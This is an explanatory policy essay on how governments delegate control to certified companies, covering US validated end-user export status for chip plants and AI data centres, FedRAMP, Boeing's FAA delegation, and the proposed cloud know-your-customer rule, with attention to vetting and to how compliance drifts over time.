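# Delegating AI safety enforcement to certified companies, and how the certification holds up over time

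## What it means to delegate enforcement to certified companies

In delegated enforcement, a government relies on a private company to apply a public control to itself, its customers or other companies. Officials usually examine the company and give it a formal status, and the company then does work that officials would otherwise do case by case. The United States has such schemes for exports of chipmaking equipment, for the safety certificates of new airliners and for the cloud services that federal agencies buy. In 2024 it opened one to foreign data centres that want advanced AI chips. Governments and AI companies are now building others to decide who may use the most capable AI models and who checks the developers.

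Certification is the decision that a company or service meets stated conditions, whatever a particular scheme calls it. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, certifies cloud services for use by US agencies. According to its *What's Changing in 2026*, the programme replaced the term "authorization" with "certification" because far too many people, some of them in government, thought "authorization" meant that the whole federal government had accepted the risk of using the service. Each agency must still decide whether to accept that risk for its own systems.

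A trusted company has a formal government status that exempts it from case-by-case approval or lets it check others. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, reviewed an export scheme in *Export Controls* (2008), the Commerce Department asked it to remove every reference to "trusted" entities, arguing that companies earned their status through rigorous screening. GAO kept the word and pointed out that Commerce officials had used it in testimony to Congress that same year. Commerce was right about how companies earned the status, but "trusted" still describes how they are treated afterwards, when officials stop looking at each transaction.

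### One shipment under two systems

A government can control a sensitive item by approving every transaction itself, or by approving a company once and relying on it from then on. The United States has done both for the same goods since 2007. For example, if an American manufacturer wants to send a plasma etching machine, which cuts circuit patterns into silicon, to a chip plant in China, the sale falls under export controls because the machine has civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers those controls.

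The manufacturer applies to BIS for an individual licence for this sale. Officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review the application, considering the type and quantity of equipment, the buyer, the stated purpose, and whether a foreign supplier could provide the same thing. If they doubt the buyer, they can ask Commerce to check it before anything ships. They can refuse the application or approve it with conditions, such as requiring the plant to use the machine only for civilian products or to make no chips with features below a certain size. The exporter holds the licence, generally for two years, and has to pass the conditions on to the plant. After delivery, US agents may visit to confirm that the machine is in the right place and is being used as the licence describes.

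In practice, oversight was weaker than this. GAO reported that between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials bound for China, and 903 of them required a visit after shipment. The visits remained limited, and Commerce barred GAO from publishing how many took place. Case-by-case approval is therefore not so strict that every alternative looks lax by comparison.

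Now suppose the plant is a validated end user (VEU), a foreign facility that US officials have approved in advance to receive listed goods without a licence for each shipment. No licensing official reviews the machine before it leaves. The manufacturer checks that the plant's address and the machine's control number appear on the public list. Under the regulation that BIS administers, the manufacturer must obtain the plant's written certification about end use before its first shipment and keep records. It must also tell the plant in writing which goods the authorization covers, though this notice may come after the goods.

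The US government no longer reviews each machine, quantity and purpose, so it cannot refuse a particular machine or attach new conditions to it. It also no longer makes visits tied to a particular machine. Other checks have moved to the plant, which now answers to the government directly instead of through its supplier. The plant must use the machine for civil purposes at the approved site. According to BIS's *Validated End-User Program FAQs*, it may not transfer the machine to an unlisted site, even within the same company. It must also track what it received and where each item went, report material changes promptly, and let US officials review its compliance on site. GAO found that BIS could also require a plant to screen its own customers, under terms set out in unpublished individual letters.

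Officials who delegate enforcement give up decisions over individual cases, and this is clearest where they have taken those decisions back. In August 2025, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) announced that three chip plants would lose their validated status at the end of that year. One of them, a memory-chip plant in Dalian, belongs to the South Korean company SK hynix. While the plant held validated status, it could receive the American equipment on its list without case-by-case approval. By November 2026, SK hynix wanted to install more American equipment there, but Commerce was reluctant to authorise the transfers because the tools might expand the plant's capacity or upgrade its technology, according to a Reuters report cited in Lee's *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (2026). Taking back this control also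 creates paperwork, which MLex's *US Commerce removes certain export privileges for Intel, Samsung* (2025) put at 1,000 additional licence applications.

### Three roles for a trusted company

A validated end user is a company trusted to control itself, as Boeing is under a US aviation programme. A unit inside Boeing represents the Federal Aviation Administration and issues airworthiness certificates, the last confirmation that a new aircraft is safe to fly. The unit is organisationally separate from the rest of the company, but the people who judge the aircraft are Boeing employees.

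Other companies are trusted to check their customers. For example, under the proposed US know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud computing, firms that rent out computing power would have to establish who their customers are and act on warning signs. Officials have long asked banks to do something similar.

The remaining group is companies trusted to assess other companies. FedRAMP relies on accredited third-party assessors, which test a company's cloud service and are paid by that company. The arrangement is common. In *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, lists imported food, children's products and medical devices among the areas that use it.

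*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal 2017) treats regulation as a relationship among a regulator, an intermediary and a target, whereas most earlier work included only the regulator and the target. In FedRAMP, the programme is the regulator, the assessor is the intermediary and the cloud company is the target. In the VEU programme, one company is both intermediary and target, so no separate intermediary checks the firm that would profit from breaking the rule. A validated plant that must also screen its buyers checks both itself and its customers.

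### Where delegation begins and ends

Self-regulation can look much like delegated enforcement from outside. Traders founded the New York Stock Exchange to keep out unreliable brokers, and Walmart imposes recycling requirements on its suppliers. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, a law review article on companies that police other companies, calls this independent enforcement because no law prompts it. He distinguishes it from encouraged enforcement, where the law gives a company a reason to police others but doesn't require it. For example, a drug company that is liable for its supplier's violations may well audit the supplier. Under mandated enforcement, the law requires the check.

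VEU status does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Nobody has to apply for it, and a plant that fails to get it can still receive goods under ordinary licences. Once admitted, though, a plant has to meet conditions that officials wrote, and officials no longer do the check themselves. Delegation differs from self-regulation because the government chooses the company, sets the terms, relies on the result and keeps the responsibility. ACUS stresses that agencies using outside assessors generally hand over technical tasks, not their legal authority, and that they have a duty to oversee the programme.

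Under ordinary licensing, by contrast, an official judges the transaction and the company obeys the decision. The difference is one of degree. In 2008 GAO described an intermediate arrangement, the special comprehensive licence, which let one exporter make repeated shipments for four years without separate review of each. Both the exporter and the recipient needed formal internal control programmes. Validated status gave broader permission, since it had no expiry date and any exporter could use it, yet an applicant only had to describe its control system.

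### The life of a scheme, and drift

Every certification scheme has to cover five stages, even if it covers them badly. Admission is the decision to certify a company. Conditions are what the company promises in return. Monitoring is how officials learn whether it keeps those promises. Sanction is how they respond if it doesn't, up to revocation, the formal withdrawal of certified status. Renewal is a fixed point at which the company has to qualify again.

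Schemes differ most over renewal. The VEU programme has none, so a plant keeps its status until officials amend or revoke it. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee that runs the programme must be unanimous to admit a plant but needs only a majority to remove one. In principle, that makes status easier to lose than to gain, but because status never expires, the committee votes on removal only if someone raises the matter. FedRAMP now combines monitoring and renewal in what it calls "ongoing certification", and a provider that stops meeting its continuing duties loses its status. Boeing's delegation comes up for renewal, but being renewed doesn't mean the company has full authority. The FAA renewed the delegation for three years in May 2025 while still not letting Boeing certify its own 737 MAX or 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026).

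Drift is the widening gap between what officials certified and what the company does, or between the stated conditions and the ones officials enforce. It occurs after a company is admitted and before any sanction. It has three sources, which call for different remedies.

A certified company may change after approval, as factories are sold, managers leave, and production lines move to new products. The Dalian plant entered the programme as an Intel facility. SK hynix completed its purchase in early 2025, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (2025) noted, yet the August notice removing the plant still listed it as Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). The old name does not prove that anyone neglected a condition, but it shows that a public list of approved companies can be out of date. For that reason, BIS requires validated end users to report material changes.

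Oversight may weaken as officials lose staff, access or interest, and conditions that nobody checks become voluntary in practice. BIS's FAQs, last updated in 2017, answer a question about how often officials deal with participants by describing regular contact, meetings and site visits during "the first three years of the program (2007-2010)". They don't describe later years. This is only a hint that oversight declined, since the agency may simply have neglected the page.

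The government may also relax the rule, so that the same certificate requires less than it did. FedRAMP used to accept dated plans for fixing security weaknesses. In 2026 it replaced them with a list of accepted weaknesses, explaining that providers had mostly used the plans to accept weaknesses for long periods anyway. One can defend the change as honest about existing practice, and FedRAMP tightened other duties in the same revision, including the duty to find and respond to vulnerabilities. Relaxation can also be deliberate and harmless. If the government decides that a type of machine no longer needs a licence, the VEU conditions on that machine lapse as well. Relaxation becomes a problem when a buyer or an official reads the certificate as if the old rule still applied.

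### Why governments delegate, and the basic objection

Defenders of these schemes first cite speed and certainty. BIS told exporters, on an archived page titled *Validated End-User Program*, that they need not worry about whether a licence application for approved items would succeed, because they did not have to file one. Two validated companies told GAO that this helped them plan years ahead. BIS used the same reasoning when it extended the programme to data centres, promising in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) that operators would meet strict security requirements "up front" and that exporters would then not need multiple individual licences. The argument concerns safety as well as convenience, because an official deciding whether a data centre may receive chips at all has more leverage over its security than one reviewing a single shipment.

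Defenders also argue that companies understand their own products and customers better than a visiting inspector can. ACUS adds that outside assessors may check more often than an agency could, gather more complete data, and work in countries where the agency has no staff.

Commerce also expected that issuing fewer licences for well-known buyers would free its staff to scrutinise obscure ones. This looked promising because the first five validated companies had accounted for 18 percent of the value of licensed trade with China in 2006. GAO was unconvinced. A Commerce official told its auditors that licence applications were rising every year, so the savings might only let the department keep oversight at its existing level. In the programme's first nine months, about 6 percent of chipmaking equipment exports to China used it. This early evidence does not refute the argument, but it shows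 that the time savings are a forecast, and somebody has to check whether staff did spend more time on obscure buyers.

The basic objection is that the company doing the checking gains from leniency. A chip plant that finds its own violation risks its supply of equipment, a cloud provider that turns away a suspicious customer loses revenue, and an assessor that fails a client may lose the client. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, an article on immigration enforcement in the *University of Illinois Law Review*, argues that expertise makes the problem worse, because the skills that let a private gatekeeper detect wrongdoing also give it the means, and often the incentive, to evade its duties. A chip plant's superior knowledge of its machines makes its records useful but also makes false records hard to catch.

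The strength of the objection depends on whether the enforcer needs the company it checks or the company needs the enforcer. Van Loo contrasts an auditor with what he calls an enforcer-firm. After a privacy settlement in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to hire an outside auditor. The auditor's main power was to refuse its approval, and Facebook could have responded by hiring someone else. By contrast, when an oil company acts as an enforcer-firm and inspects a contractor's drilling platform, the contractor needs the oil company's business. FedRAMP's assessors are in the auditor's position. Cloud providers fall somewhere between, because they can cut off a customer, which may hurt it badly, but the customer is the one paying. Van Loo thinks mandated policing by large firms is too new to support strong conclusions about whether it works.

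Boeing provides a rare direct comparison of certification by a company and by its regulator. The FAA stopped Boeing from certifying its own 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, after two fatal crashes, and its 787s in 2022, over production quality. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the FAA saw comparable quality findings whether it or Boeing did the work. In July 2026 it gave the task back to Boeing in full, saying its inspectors could then spend more time on risks earlier in production. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, so the trial is weak evidence of how Boeing's certification unit will behave when nobody is doing so. The FAA could run the trial only because its own inspectors were still able to do the work.

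## How a foreign facility becomes a validated end user

Officials stop reviewing individual shipments once a plant becomes a validated end user, so the programme depends heavily on how well they choose its members. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statement of Under Secretary of Commerce Mario Mancuso* (2008), a reply to a critical newspaper article, Mancuso, who then ran the agency, said that candidates underwent a "much more rigorous and demanding interagency review" than an individual licence required.

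### What an applicant submits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the programme in July 2006, received 57 public comments totalling more than a thousand pages, and issued the final rule, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls*, in June 2007. The rule also required exporters to get a licence to send China about 20 more kinds of product if they knew that the buyer intended a military use. BIS wanted to make trade easier with proven civilian buyers while making it harder to supply the Chinese military.

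A plant can apply for itself, or an exporter can apply on its behalf. Officials can also nominate a plant, which is free to decline. Several commenters feared that rejection would act as an unofficial blacklisting, so BIS specified in the rule that it doesn't affect a plant's access to ordinary licences. BIS tells the applicant and the plant the outcome but publishes only changes to the list of approved companies, so outsiders can't tell how many candidates fail, which would be the simplest measure of how demanding the review is.

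The application must describe the plant's business, owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any corporate relationship with government or military organisations. It must list every item the plant wants, with its control number, technical specifications, intended use and the address where the plant will use it. The applicant also explains how the plant will meet the rule's record-keeping requirements. Someone with authority to bind the plant must sign a statement on its letterhead, acknowledging that diverting the goods is illegal and accepting the programme's conditions on civil use, records and on-site reviews.

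The applicant reports nearly all of this information about itself. The rule treats the information as a continuing representation, so it remains binding after approval and the plant has to report material changes.

### How the committee decides

The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and other agencies where appropriate. It has 30 calendar days from the time its members receive a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information. Admission requires a unanimous vote, so one department can block a candidate. A department that disagrees with the outcome can take the case to a higher interagency committee, as it could with a disputed licence.

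The committee considers whether the plant has worked only for civil purposes, whether it has complied with US export controls, whether it can meet the programme's conditions, and what relationships it has with American and foreign companies. It also looks at the host government's export controls. The rule does not weight these factors, and failing one does not automatically disqualify a plant. The committee also considers whether officials need to visit before approval, so it can admit a plant on documents and intelligence alone.

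BIS turned down several requests for easier entry. It refused to give subsidiaries of American companies a lighter procedure or automatically admit companies it had already cleared under the special comprehensive licence. One commenter proposed a "gold card" that would let certain American exporters sell a set range of products to any qualified Chinese customer. BIS replied that the government had to keep the power to decide which customers were qualified.

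### What approval fixes

An approved company's entry on the public list gives its name, the addresses where it may receive goods and the items it may receive at each. BIS meant the items to fit the company's business, and said in 2007 that it would not let a chemical factory receive chipmaking equipment under the programme, or a computer plant receive aircraft parts. No company may use the programme to receive items that the United States controls for missile technology or crime control reasons. Adding an item to an existing entry takes another unanimous vote.

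Some entries are precise. A Boeing composites factory in Tianjin may receive certain machine tools only if their accuracy is no finer than 13 microns. The Dalian memory-chip plant had one list of items for the factory and a shorter one for a warehouse in the port. BIS uses the individual letters that GAO described for conditions it prefers not to publish.

Entries can also be very broad. BIS first approved Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK hynix's in Wuxi to receive items on a list of control numbers. In October 2023 it rewrote each entry to cover every item under US export jurisdiction necessary for making a particular type of memory chip, except extreme ultraviolet equipment, which prints the finest circuit patterns. An entry like that covers almost an entire production line, and the plant and its suppliers judge what is "necessary".

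### The first five companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named the first five validated end users in October 2007 (*New BIS Program Changes Export Rules on Targeted Products*, 2007). Two were Chinese operations of American chip-industry firms, Applied Materials and National Semiconductor. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and Shanghai Hua Hong NEC were foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The fifth was BHA Aerocomposite Parts in Tianjin, which made composite parts for civil airliners, including the Boeing 787. The five had accounted for 150 export licences between 2002 and 2006, so officials had a record to examine.

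Within three months the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research organisation that opposes the spread of weapons technology, argued that two of the five, Hua Hong NEC and BHA, should never have passed. Its report *In China We Trust?* (2008) traced the ownership of both.

China Electronics Corporation, a state conglomerate that made both military and consumer electronics, controlled Hua Hong NEC through a chain of companies. The US Justice Department had described another of the conglomerate's subsidiaries as a "technology procurement arm of the People's Liberation Army". The State Department had penalised a third in December 2006 under a law against arming Iran and Syria. Hua Hong NEC could now import pressure transducers without a licence. Both chip factories and centrifuge plants that enrich uranium use these instruments.

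The Wisconsin Project objected to all three of BHA's owners. AVIC I, the Chinese owner, built fighters and nuclear-capable bombers, and the United States had sanctioned its trading arm over dealings with Iran. Boeing had agreed in 2006 to pay $15 million over exports to China of a sensor that can guide missiles as well as aircraft. The State Department said Boeing had continued the exports after repeated warnings. In the same year, Hexcel, an American maker of advanced materials, had settled charges that included three illegal shipments of carbon fabric to China. Under the new programme, Hexcel could ship the same fabric to BHA without a licence.

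The Wisconsin Project argued that diversion would be easy and hard to detect, though it did not show that either company had diverted anything. A validated company could order more than it needed and pass the surplus to a military affiliate, while officials would see only annual reports on what exporters had sent. If officials found out, the company might lose only its validated status. The Project's best precedent involved a subsidiary of AVIC I's trading arm. In the 1990s, American machine tools bound for a civilian project in China turned up elsewhere, several of them at a factory that made fighters and cruise missiles. Investigators discovered this because of conditions attached to the export licence, which the new programme no longer required.

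The organisation called on Commerce to suspend the programme until GAO had investigated the selection process. It wanted two automatic disqualifications if the programme resumed. A plant would fail if any of its full or part owners, or their subsidiaries, made military products that could benefit from the goods in question. It would also fail if the US government had punished any of those companies over exports in the previous five years.

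### How Commerce answered, and how the choice looks now

Commerce did not dispute the ownership links, but Mancuso argued that they did not matter much. In a February 2008 speech reported by The Washington Times (2008), he said that the Wisconsin Project had made a "leap of logic" from sanctioned state companies to the two plants, because the ties between them were "very, very attenuated". He said that officials had considered corporate affiliations, using both classified and public information, and that every department involved had agreed. He added that nobody could trade in China without dealing with some government affiliate. *Some China firms avoid U.S. technology transfer licenses* (Weisman, 2008) reports that spokesmen for Boeing and Hexcel also defended the choice, saying that BHA had no ties to the Chinese military.

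The case against Hua Hong NEC was stronger than the case against BHA. The export lawyer Clif Burns, in Export Law Blog's *Two of Five BIS Validated End Users Linked to Chinese Military* (2008), thought the approval of Hua Hong NEC "clearly seems problematic" but was less convinced about BHA. He thought BHA's two American partners made diversion to the Chinese military less likely, and neither partner's past violations had involved such exports. Burns put AVIC I's share of BHA at one-third and Weisman put it at 20 percent, but the Americans held the majority on either figure. The Wisconsin Project's second disqualification would also have excluded any plant in which Boeing held a stake, which is severe for a programme meant to reward reliable buyers, though it was fair to raise Boeing's record.

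Mancuso and his critics disagreed about whether officials should judge the plant, as Commerce did, or the corporate family, as the Wisconsin Project did. Judging the plant makes more sense for a large machine, which an inspector can find bolted to the floor years later, than for carbon fibre, chemicals and small instruments. A factory uses these up or stores them in quantity, so a missing portion is hard to notice. Both disputed approvals included some of these harder-to-track goods.

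The Wisconsin Project also suspected that Commerce had favoured large buyers to cut its licensing workload, and asked for an assurance that workload would play no part in future decisions. Commerce had publicised the companies' large share of licensed trade when it announced their approval, but a careful committee could also have chosen them because the largest buyers have the longest records. The committee's reasoning is not public and relied partly on classified material, so outsiders had to trust its unanimous judgment.

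The dispute over vetting had little effect on the programme. By December 2008 Commerce had drafted an order suspending it because China refused to accept full inspections, and the draft absolved the five companies of blame. *US says reached dual-use trade deal with China* (Reuters, 2009) reports that Washington and Beijing reached an agreement in January 2009 that would allow the programme to operate in full. BIS added another Chinese company that April. When Commerce approved Aviza Technology China, the Wisconsin Project objected again, citing a risk that goods would reach Iran or Syria.

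Both disputed plants were still on the list in October 2024, BHA as Boeing Tianjin Composites and Hua Hong NEC as part of its successor, Shanghai Huahong Grace. SMIC was no longer on it. The Wisconsin Project had raised no objection to SMIC in 2008, but in December 2020 Commerce placed SMIC on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods, and cited its links to China's military industry. This suggests that neither the committee's review nor the critics' ownership test was good at predicting which approval the government would regret. It doesn't prove that the committee was wrong about SMIC in 2007, since both the company and American policy towards China changed a great deal in thirteen years.

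### Admitting a data centre

Chipmaking equipment is useful only where it is installed, but a customer on another continent can rent the computing power of AI chips in a data centre. When BIS extended the programme to data centres, it therefore had to ask who would use the chips as well as where they would be. It set out the terms in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which took effect on 2 October 2024.

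The new Data Center VEU status was open to facilities in any country where advanced AI chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo. This excluded China, where most ordinary validated end users are. An approved centre could receive anything on the US control list that it needed to operate, except military items and the missile and crime-control items that no validated end user may have. BIS expected about ten applications.

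An applicant submitted everything that a chip plant would, and a good deal more:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented disclosure
- its dealings with any organisation on the Entity List or a related list of military buyers
- its physical security, the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in to its systems, and the design of its network
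- an information security plan covering monitoring, personnel, the response to incidents and the amount of computing power each use required
- a plan to keep Chinese equipment and suppliers out of the centre

The operator's government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure. A company could not give these assurances itself, so even a very well-run data centre would not qualify if its government was unwilling to negotiate with the Commerce and State Departments. This gave the United States a way to influence the host country's policy as well as the operator's.

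If the committee agreed, BIS would send a letter listing the permitted items and the conditions, which officials would tailor to the risk. In the notice's examples, an operator might have to bar anyone working for a company or country of concern, admit US inspectors, and refuse to provide such customers with computing power above a threshold, for which the notice gives no number. Every six months the operator would report which chips it held, when they had arrived, who its customers were and how they were using the computing power. It could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* noted that BIS opened applications while it was still working on further guidance.

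Outsiders can verify some of these conditions more fully than others. The number and location of the chips are the easiest to check. Exporters file shipping documents with the US government for every shipment under the programme, so officials can compare deliveries with the operator's inventory and then visit to count the racks. A visitor can also inspect locks, cameras and guards, and look for Chinese networking equipment, but sees the building only as it is that day.

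Rules about people are harder to check. To find out whether the operator has kept out employees of a listed company, an official needs personnel files and login records that the operator itself keeps. An outside monitor could copy those records continuously. The notice includes third-party monitoring among the security measures an applicant might describe, but does not require it.

The limit on computing power is the hardest condition to verify and the one that matters most for AI. An inspector can't tell by looking at a rack whether a customer is training a weapons model or a translation tool. The operator knows how much computing power each account uses, but it may not know who is behind the account. A buyer from an embargoed country could divide its work among several companies registered elsewhere and keep each one under the threshold. The operator would then unknowingly submit inaccurate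 reports. For this condition, the United States would rely on the data centre to check its customers, as it has proposed that American cloud providers do.

### From approving sites to approving companies

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration replaced the scheme with BIS's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), extended chip controls to most of the world and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could receive chips under a licence exception. Most other countries had a national allocation, and officials would refuse further licences once exporters had filled it.

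The rule divided validated data-centre operators into two classes. A universal validated end user was a company headquartered in the United States or one of the allied countries. A single authorization let it build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It had to keep at least three-quarters of its advanced computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. A national validated end user could be headquartered anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but its authorization covered only specified locations, with a ceiling on computing power that rose over time.

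Under the 2007 rule and the October 2024 version, officials approved a particular site. A universal authorization covered buildings that did not yet exist, in countries the company might not yet have chosen, so officials would be relying on the company's security standards and its willingness to apply them everywhere. This would have suited the large American cloud companies and spared BIS many decisions, but it would also have removed the site review when a company moved into an unfamiliar country.

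Under the rule, a single recipient could obtain chips equivalent to roughly 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 processors each year without a licence or validated status. BIS also required companies from allied countries that wanted to store the most powerful American models abroad to meet parts of the security guidelines for validated end users, whether or not the facility held validated status.

Companies never had to comply with most of the rule. Its main requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. AGORA lists the rule as defunct.

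### Foreign AI data centres in late 2026

Probably no data centre ever obtained validated status. The list that BIS published with the October 2024 rule contained only the older kind of authorization, but it dates from the scheme's first day and so doesn't cover later decisions. The terms changed in January and collapsed in May. An operator would have had to persuade its government to negotiate with Washington and get through the committee within a few months, while BIS was still explaining the rules.

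The law in late 2026 is also uncertain. BIS had required licences for advanced AI chips since October 2022, and in 2023 it extended the requirement beyond China to more countries, including the Gulf states. Those controls predate the diffusion rule and did not depend on it. Unless BIS has since issued the promised replacement, an exporter needs a licence to supply chips to a large data centre in the Gulf, and officials again decide case by case.

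In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if it met security and reporting requirements. These requirements resemble those in the Data Center VEU rule, but officials imposed them without needing a certification scheme. Approving a fixed quantity also let officials review each company again before it expanded.

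## Cloud providers as checkers of their customers

A data centre can't turn away forbidden customers unless it knows who its customers are. In January 2024, eight months before the validated end-user programme opened to foreign data centres, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal covered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent computing power, storage and networking to run their own software.

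In BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Commerce Department explained that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to others. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are, so investigators may not get a name even if they go to court for it. The department also worried that a foreign customer could rent enough computing power to train an AI model that would help with attacks.

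The proposal was based on two presidential orders. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added the duties concerning foreign resellers and AI training.

### What providers would have to do

Each provider would write and follow a customer identification programme suited to its size, products and risks. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), the provider would first find out whether a new customer and all its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner is anyone who substantially controls the customer or owns at least a quarter of it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the rule would not apply to the account.

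The provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, the places where the customer would use the service, and the internet addresses used to log in. It would then check the customer's identity, with documents or by other means, as it chose, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Commerce decided against requiring national identity numbers, which it thought too burdensome to verify. The provider would also set its own rules for refusing, restricting or closing accounts it could not verify, and would keep its records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

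A provider that sold through foreign resellers would have to make sure each one ran a similar programme. If it knew that a reseller had not fixed a failure, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

Once a year, the provider would certify its programme to Commerce. It would describe its verification tools, list its foreign resellers and report how many foreign accounts it had not verified and when it would close each one. It would also attest that it had updated the programme for new services and threats, and file the same information for each reseller. Commerce could demand a copy of any programme within ten days, assess providers that looked risky and ask for an audit. It did not plan to approve programmes in advance, but it asked commenters whether it should, and whether it should require outside audits.

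Commerce would therefore rely on cloud providers before examining them, whereas officials examine a chip plant before giving it validated status. Commerce would find weak providers mainly by reading their self-reports.

Providers would also have to tell Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign person was using their service to train a large model that could aid malicious cyber activity. Commerce would define such models by technical conditions, possibly including the computing power used in training, and update the conditions as technology changed. The provider would have to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of computing operations, the training dates, the type of chip and the precautions against theft of the finished model. In one of Commerce's examples, a company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign customer and has to report it after learning partway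 through that the model will be more capable than planned.

A provider could not escape this duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. Commerce defined "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials could infer that awareness from such avoidance.

Finally, under what the proposal called "special measures", the Secretary of Commerce could order providers to ban or restrict accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of malicious use, or for customers in a whole country where many people obtained American services for that purpose. The Secretary would first consult other departments and weigh the harm to American providers and legitimate business. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it, and providers would have 180 days after the decision to comply. That delay makes special measures of little use against hackers who change servers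 quickly, but they could work against a reseller that keeps serving such people.

Breaking the rule could bring a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. A false certification would itself be a violation.

### A trusted status for providers that catch abuse

A provider could avoid most of these duties by obtaining an exemption, the part of the proposal that most resembles validated status. The provider would set up an abuse deterrence programme to detect and stop malicious use, and ask the Secretary of Commerce to find that it followed good security practice. The Secretary would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before deciding.

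Under such a programme, the provider lists warning signs, or "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or a complaint from a victim. It looks for them and decides how to respond, for instance by watching the account, contacting the customer, closing the account or calling the police. The board or a senior manager approves the programme. Commerce would also look favourably on a provider that voluntarily helped police investigations and joined a consortium that pooled data on malicious use.

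An exempt provider would not need to run a customer identification programme, file the annual certification or undergo Commerce's compliance assessments. It would still have to report AI training and would be subject to penalties. It would send Commerce a yearly notice of changes, and Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time. Like validated status, the exemption would have no expiry date.

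The exemption has a sensible rationale. A careful criminal looks much like any other customer when he opens an account, and his later activity exposes him. A provider with good detection may therefore stop more attacks than one with thorough paperwork. Some commenters still urged Commerce to allow no exemptions, arguing that they defeated the purpose of the 2021 order. Their objection is strongest where investigators need a name, because an exempt provider might shut an attacker down within an hour but have no verified identity to give the police. Such a provider would also have to tell Commerce who was training a large AI model without having been required to verify that customer's identity.

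Commerce had not decided what a provider must do to earn an exemption, and asked commenters which security practices should count. The largest firms would probably qualify most easily, since they can afford specialist security teams. Commerce judged that four large providers dominated the market. If all four obtained exemptions, the identity rules would apply only to the other providers.

### One customer and a reseller

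Suppose someone in Iran wants American computing power to develop hacking tools and sets up a company in Cyprus to buy it. The company approaches a reseller in Singapore, which rents capacity from an American provider and resells it.

The reseller asks who owns the company, and the company names a Cypriot director. The reseller can look the company up in a public register, but the register may contain only what the founders reported. At this stage, the government is relying on the customer's word.

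The reseller must now decide whether it has a reasonable belief about the customer's identity. It designed the check itself and earns money only if the account opens. No official sees the file, so the government depends on the reseller's judgment.

The American provider may never deal with the Cypriot company. Each year the provider collects a description of the reseller's programme and the number of customers the reseller could not verify, and sends them to Commerce. That number does not include the Cypriot company, because the reseller thinks it has verified the company. Commerce is therefore relying on the provider's report of what the reseller said about the customer.

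Some months later, the company starts training an AI model. The reseller must tell the provider within 15 days of learning this, and the provider must tell Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The reseller can probably see how much computing power the company is using, but it relies largely on the customer to say what the work is for and how many operations are planned. If the Iranian buyer has split the work among several companies, the reseller may not notice a large training run.

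A customer's owner may also change. The reseller's programme must require customers to report new beneficial owners, and must include periodic checks that the information is still accurate. The government relies on the customer to report the change, or on the reseller to notice it.

Then the FBI traces an intrusion to one of the provider's servers and asks who was renting it. The provider asks the reseller, whose file has the wrong owner's name. But the file also contains payment details, a telephone number and a log of the internet addresses used to manage the account, with dates and times. Without the rule, the reseller might have kept none of this. So the rule could help investigators even when the identity check fails, and Commerce said that making such records easier to get was one of the rule's purposes.

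### The objections and Commerce's replies

Commerce estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. It assumed 25 providers and no American resellers for the low figure, and added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers for the high one, though most of them probably don't sell cloud services. It could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers treat that information as confidential, but it hoped to learn more from the certification forms.

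To limit the cost, Commerce let providers design their own programmes and allowed American resellers to adopt their supplier's. It refused to exempt small companies as a group, arguing that attackers could use them to reach the whole network. It estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes on average to identify a customer, verify the identity and record the result. That is enough time to check a passport and a payment card, but hardly enough to trace a chain of ownership like the one the Wisconsin Project found behind the Hua Hong NEC chip plant.

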